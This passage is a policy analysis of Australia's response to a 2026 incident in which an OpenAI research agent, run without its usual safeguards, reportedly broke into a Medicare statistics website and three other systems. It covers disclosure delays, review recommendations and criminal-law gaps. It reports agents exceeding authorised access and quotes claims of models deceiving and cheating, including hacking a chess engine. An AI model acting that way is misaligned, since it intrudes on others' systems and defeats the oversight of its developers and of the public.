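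The Lowy Institute's *Australia bets old laws manage new AI risks* called this a "structural gamble", since some risks cut across privacy, competition, employment and national security law at once. ADM+S's *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, an academic critique, noted that the official plan to keep Australians safe was a single section of a longer document. It also acknowledged, in the government's favour, that erratic rules deter innovation, and added that Australia has limited influence because it is a small player in AI.

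Technology-neutral laws can still contain assumptions about technology. For example, a ban on entering a computer without permission names no device or program, but it may assume that a human decides to enter.

The government had begun to plan more specific measures by mid-2026. In July it announced an Office of AI and a set of Australian Standards for AI (Gupta, 2026, *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules*). The assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, warned that the most advanced models were showing "early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness" (AAP, *Cheating, deceiving*). In one test, models that had to beat a strong chess program hacked it instead. The government did not yet know that an AI agent had already broken into one of its websites.

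### The break-in and the slow warning

Early on 19 June 2026 in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website for figures from the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed these events and the response from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

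The agent read some of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or login details. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the data the agent reached were aggregated and had since become public. The agent also got into three other systems that month, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

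OpenAI found the intrusion by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had a record of the incident by 12 August but took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments, uses to collect security tips from the public. *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that staff checked that inbox once a day. They found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, began verifying it the following Monday and confirmed the weakness on the Tuesday.

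The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

| Event | Date in Australia, 2026 | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI has a record of the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | At least 29 |
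| Staff find the email | 11 September | 1 |
| Prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 8 |
| Government publishes recommendations | 10 November | 52 |

The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and 83 of those days passed before OpenAI sent its email. California's 15-day reporting deadline, counted from 12 August, would have brought the warning forward by two weeks, but it would not have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI may not have known what its own agent had done. To shorten that period, developers have to monitor agents while they run.

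### What the Rapid Review found

The government commissioned a Rapid Review in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) ran it with other agencies, including Services Australia, the national signals intelligence agency and the AI Safety Institute. Some of these agencies had handled the incident, so they were partly reviewing their own work. On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It initially withheld the report, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

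PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but called its later cooperation constructive. OpenAI largely agreed. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised for the intrusions and admitted that it should have handled its response better. White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, also apologised to members of parliament.

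The reviewers also found that the government's procedures for cyber incidents were well designed for malicious activity, but not for recognising or responding to a novel incident of this kind. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they didn't consider early on what it meant for policy and law.

An official could have judged the incident minor by asking only who broke in, whether they took anything sensitive and whether they still had access. The intruder was a well-known company that apparently took nothing sensitive and apparently no longer had access. An official who also asked whether the company had meant to break in, and whether its other agents were doing the same elsewhere, would have seen a larger problem.

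Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". His statement fits the reviewers' praise for the procedures against malicious attacks but omits their criticism. In October the government also had to take down several websites and urgently patch them after researchers used AI to find weaknesses in a common programming language.

### Reporting, and the fear of punishment

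The third recommendation is that the government consider requiring AI companies to report safety incidents by a deadline, including "misaligned behaviour", which means a model acting against its developer's intentions. By contrast, Australian laws on reporting cyber incidents mostly put the duty on the organisation whose systems or data were breached, because it is likely to notice first, but Services Australia did not notice the Medicare incident. A developer with full records of what its agents did is often better placed to know, although in July it was Hugging Face that told OpenAI about the attack on its own servers.

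The reviewers also want companies to report near misses and suggested protecting those that do. They compared this protection to Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how officials can use what a company tells them about a cyber incident, so that companies are less afraid to seek help.

Such protection could conflict with the new criminal penalties the government is also considering. A company that expects prosecution has a reason to describe an incident vaguely or to search its old records less thoroughly. One solution would be to protect information that a company reports promptly and to punish concealment or long delay. OpenAI's four weeks of silence would then have counted against it, though not its search through billions of past runs.

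Two other recommendations rely on closer relations with AI developers. Officials would explore staff exchanges with them and encourage them to base research and safety work in Australia, partly to gain leverage over them. But investment in Australia can also give developers leverage over the government. OpenAI, for example, is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney, and penalising the company could put such investment at risk.

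### An act without an intention

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. Australia's Criminal Code, for instance, makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, but the prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised.

If a human researcher had entered the portal as the agent did, a prosecutor could have looked for evidence of what that person knew and intended. Nobody can charge the agent. OpenAI's staff had asked for research on medical spending and may not have known the portal existed. If they did not, the company provided the agent without intending it to enter the portal, and the law has no settled way to treat what happened inside the software as anyone's state of mind.

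Ten months before the incident, Good Ancestors warned that cybercrime offences "may struggle" when an agent separates the act from the intention. It said an agent could commit a crime without its maker being held responsible, but also that a person who gave an agent a lawful task could become an "inadvertent" cybercriminal if the agent broke into a computer system while doing it.

Existing law arguably already covers companies in OpenAI's position. The Criminal Code lets a court find that a company had the required intention if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. A prosecutor could argue that running AI agents without the usual safeguards, where they could reach other people's websites, shows such a culture. But the Code makes a company answerable for the physical acts of its employees, officers and agents, and in law an agent is normally a person or company authorised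 to act for another. A court would have to stretch the word to include software, and judges tend to read criminal laws narrowly.

Others defend the requirement of intention because it protects people from prosecution for accidents they could not have foreseen. Weakening it for every computer offence would expose users with lawful purposes to prosecution, as well as large developers.

Several Australian AI experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted, according to Information Age. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argued that the people who run AI companies should be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to deter them. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether this was because the company hadn't technically broken the law.

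Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". His comparison with a gun suggests a compromise, because criminal law has long punished people who kill through gross carelessness with a weapon, even if they never meant to fire it. A similar AI offence would depend on how careful the company had been, and prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone intended the break-in.

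### A duty to prevent harm

The review's eighth recommendation asks the Attorney-General's Department, the federal police and others to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be guilty if an AI model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Under that offence, a company is guilty if an associate pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

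Applying the proposal to the Medicare incident shows what lawmakers would still have to settle:

- **Who developed the model.** OpenAI did, and has never disputed it.
- **Whether the conduct was harmful.** A prosecutor could point to the intrusion and the cost of investigating it. OpenAI could reply that the agent saw only aggregated figures and program files.
- **Whether the company took reasonable steps.** The agent ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. But Australia had no binding standard in June 2026 for how developers should contain an agent in training, so a court would have had to set one after the event.
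- **Whether late notice counts.** It would not, because the offence concerns preventing harm. Only a separate reporting duty would cover the delay.

Asked if OpenAI would have broken such laws in June, Albanese avoided a clear reply, according to Bot Mutiny.

An offence aimed at developers would also not cover a business that buys a well-made agent and gives it reckless instructions. With open-weight models, a developer may have installed sensible safeguards that somebody else removed. The Productivity Commission's fifth step suggests another approach, a technology-neutral offence that could apply to any company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop an automated system under its control from doing what would be a crime if a person did it. This would cover the reckless business as well as the developer, and courts would not have to decide what counts as an AI model. It would still need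 a standard of care, and businesses that run simple software might fear prosecution for ordinary faults.

### The regulator that Australia has announced

On the day it published the recommendations, the government also announced an AI safety regulator and six duties for developers of the most advanced models. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
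- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government quickly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

The first duty would apply before a model has any customers, closing the gap left by rules that apply only to particular uses of AI. The last should make the rules easier to keep current, though the government has not explained who would update the standards or how often.

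None of this is law yet. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the regulator depends on legislation that sets the standards. Ministers plan to bring that legislation to parliament in 2027. At the time of the announcement, the government promised significant penalties but gave no amounts and no date for the bill. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) reported that the government had started consulting in October on mandatory standards for the safety of advanced models and for data centres' use of power and water. The European Union and California had already passed laws requiring some developers to report incidents when Albanese called Australia "a first mover in this space".

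The proposed duties would apply to companies that operate in Australia, but an agent needs only an internet connection to reach an Australian website. A regulator could threaten OpenAI's business in the country. A foreign developer with no customers or offices there might ignore the regulator, and Australia would then need help from the developer's government.

The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent evaluations. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, a professional body, asked where the government would find people with the skills to do them.

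The government announced the regulator less than a year after the National AI Plan. The Medicare incident probably explains only part of the change, because the government had announced its AI standards in July, two months before it heard about the intrusion. The incident seems to have sped up a response that officials had already begun, as happened with steamboats and medicines.

The detection lag is about 16 months if it runs from July 2025, when OpenAI launched an agent for the public, to November 2026, when the government accepted that it should consider changing the criminal law. The decision lag had lasted less than a month by early December, but it will continue until a new law is in force.

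### Whether the stress test foresaw the incident

Good Ancestors' submission of August 2025 resembles the later events closely in some respects:

| Subject | Submission, August 2025 | Events of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The act | An agent doing market research breaks into confidential databases | An agent researching medical spending breaks into a statistics portal |
| The criminal law | Offences may not fit when act and intention are separate | The government considers a "failure to prevent" offence |
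| The official response | Cybersecurity frameworks assume human adversaries | Incident procedures were built for malicious activity |
| Disclosure | Australia relies on what AI labs choose to reveal | OpenAI takes 83 days to send a warning |
| Who ran the agent | A user | The developer, during internal training and evaluation |
| Size of the harm | 47% of experts think at least nine deaths or A$20 million in costs likely within five years | No deaths and no known loss of personal data |

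The matches in the first four rows are impressive, but they come from examples and arguments that the charity's staff wrote. The experts rated a whole category of threat, and the 80 per cent who called the measures inadequate would have done so whichever unauthorised act came next. The survey therefore identified the general type of gap, while the accompanying analysis came close to this particular one. A government that read only the percentages would have learned that experts were worried, but not that its cybercrime offences depended on a human's intention.

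The example of an agent breaking into databases was an informed guess, since the submission cites Anthropic research to support its claim that agents tend to fixate on a goal and ignore secondary instructions. The survey's categories were less precise than the example. The survey defined an unauthorised action as the competent pursuit of a goal that nobody intended, but the Medicare agent pursued its assigned goal by means that nobody had approved. An evaluator could also classify the case as loss of control, since that category included AI labs whose models bypass containment. Respondents had given these two threats very different odds of causing harm, 47 and 18 per cent, so how accurate the forecast looks depends on which category the evaluator chooses.

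The incident also can't confirm the experts' forecasts of harm, which run to 2030, because it was far too small to count as moderate on their scale. It was one case of unauthorised action, so it isn't evidence for or against the ratings for open-weight misuse or weapons.

One of the charity's recommendations, a specialised system for responding to AI incidents, required no legislation. The Department of Home Affairs had received the recommendation almost ten months before the agent reached the portal. Officials could have given AI developers an emergency contact staffed around the clock and rehearsed what to do if a company reported its own agent. That might have cut most of the nine days between OpenAI's email and the call to the prime minister's office, but none of the 83 days before the email.
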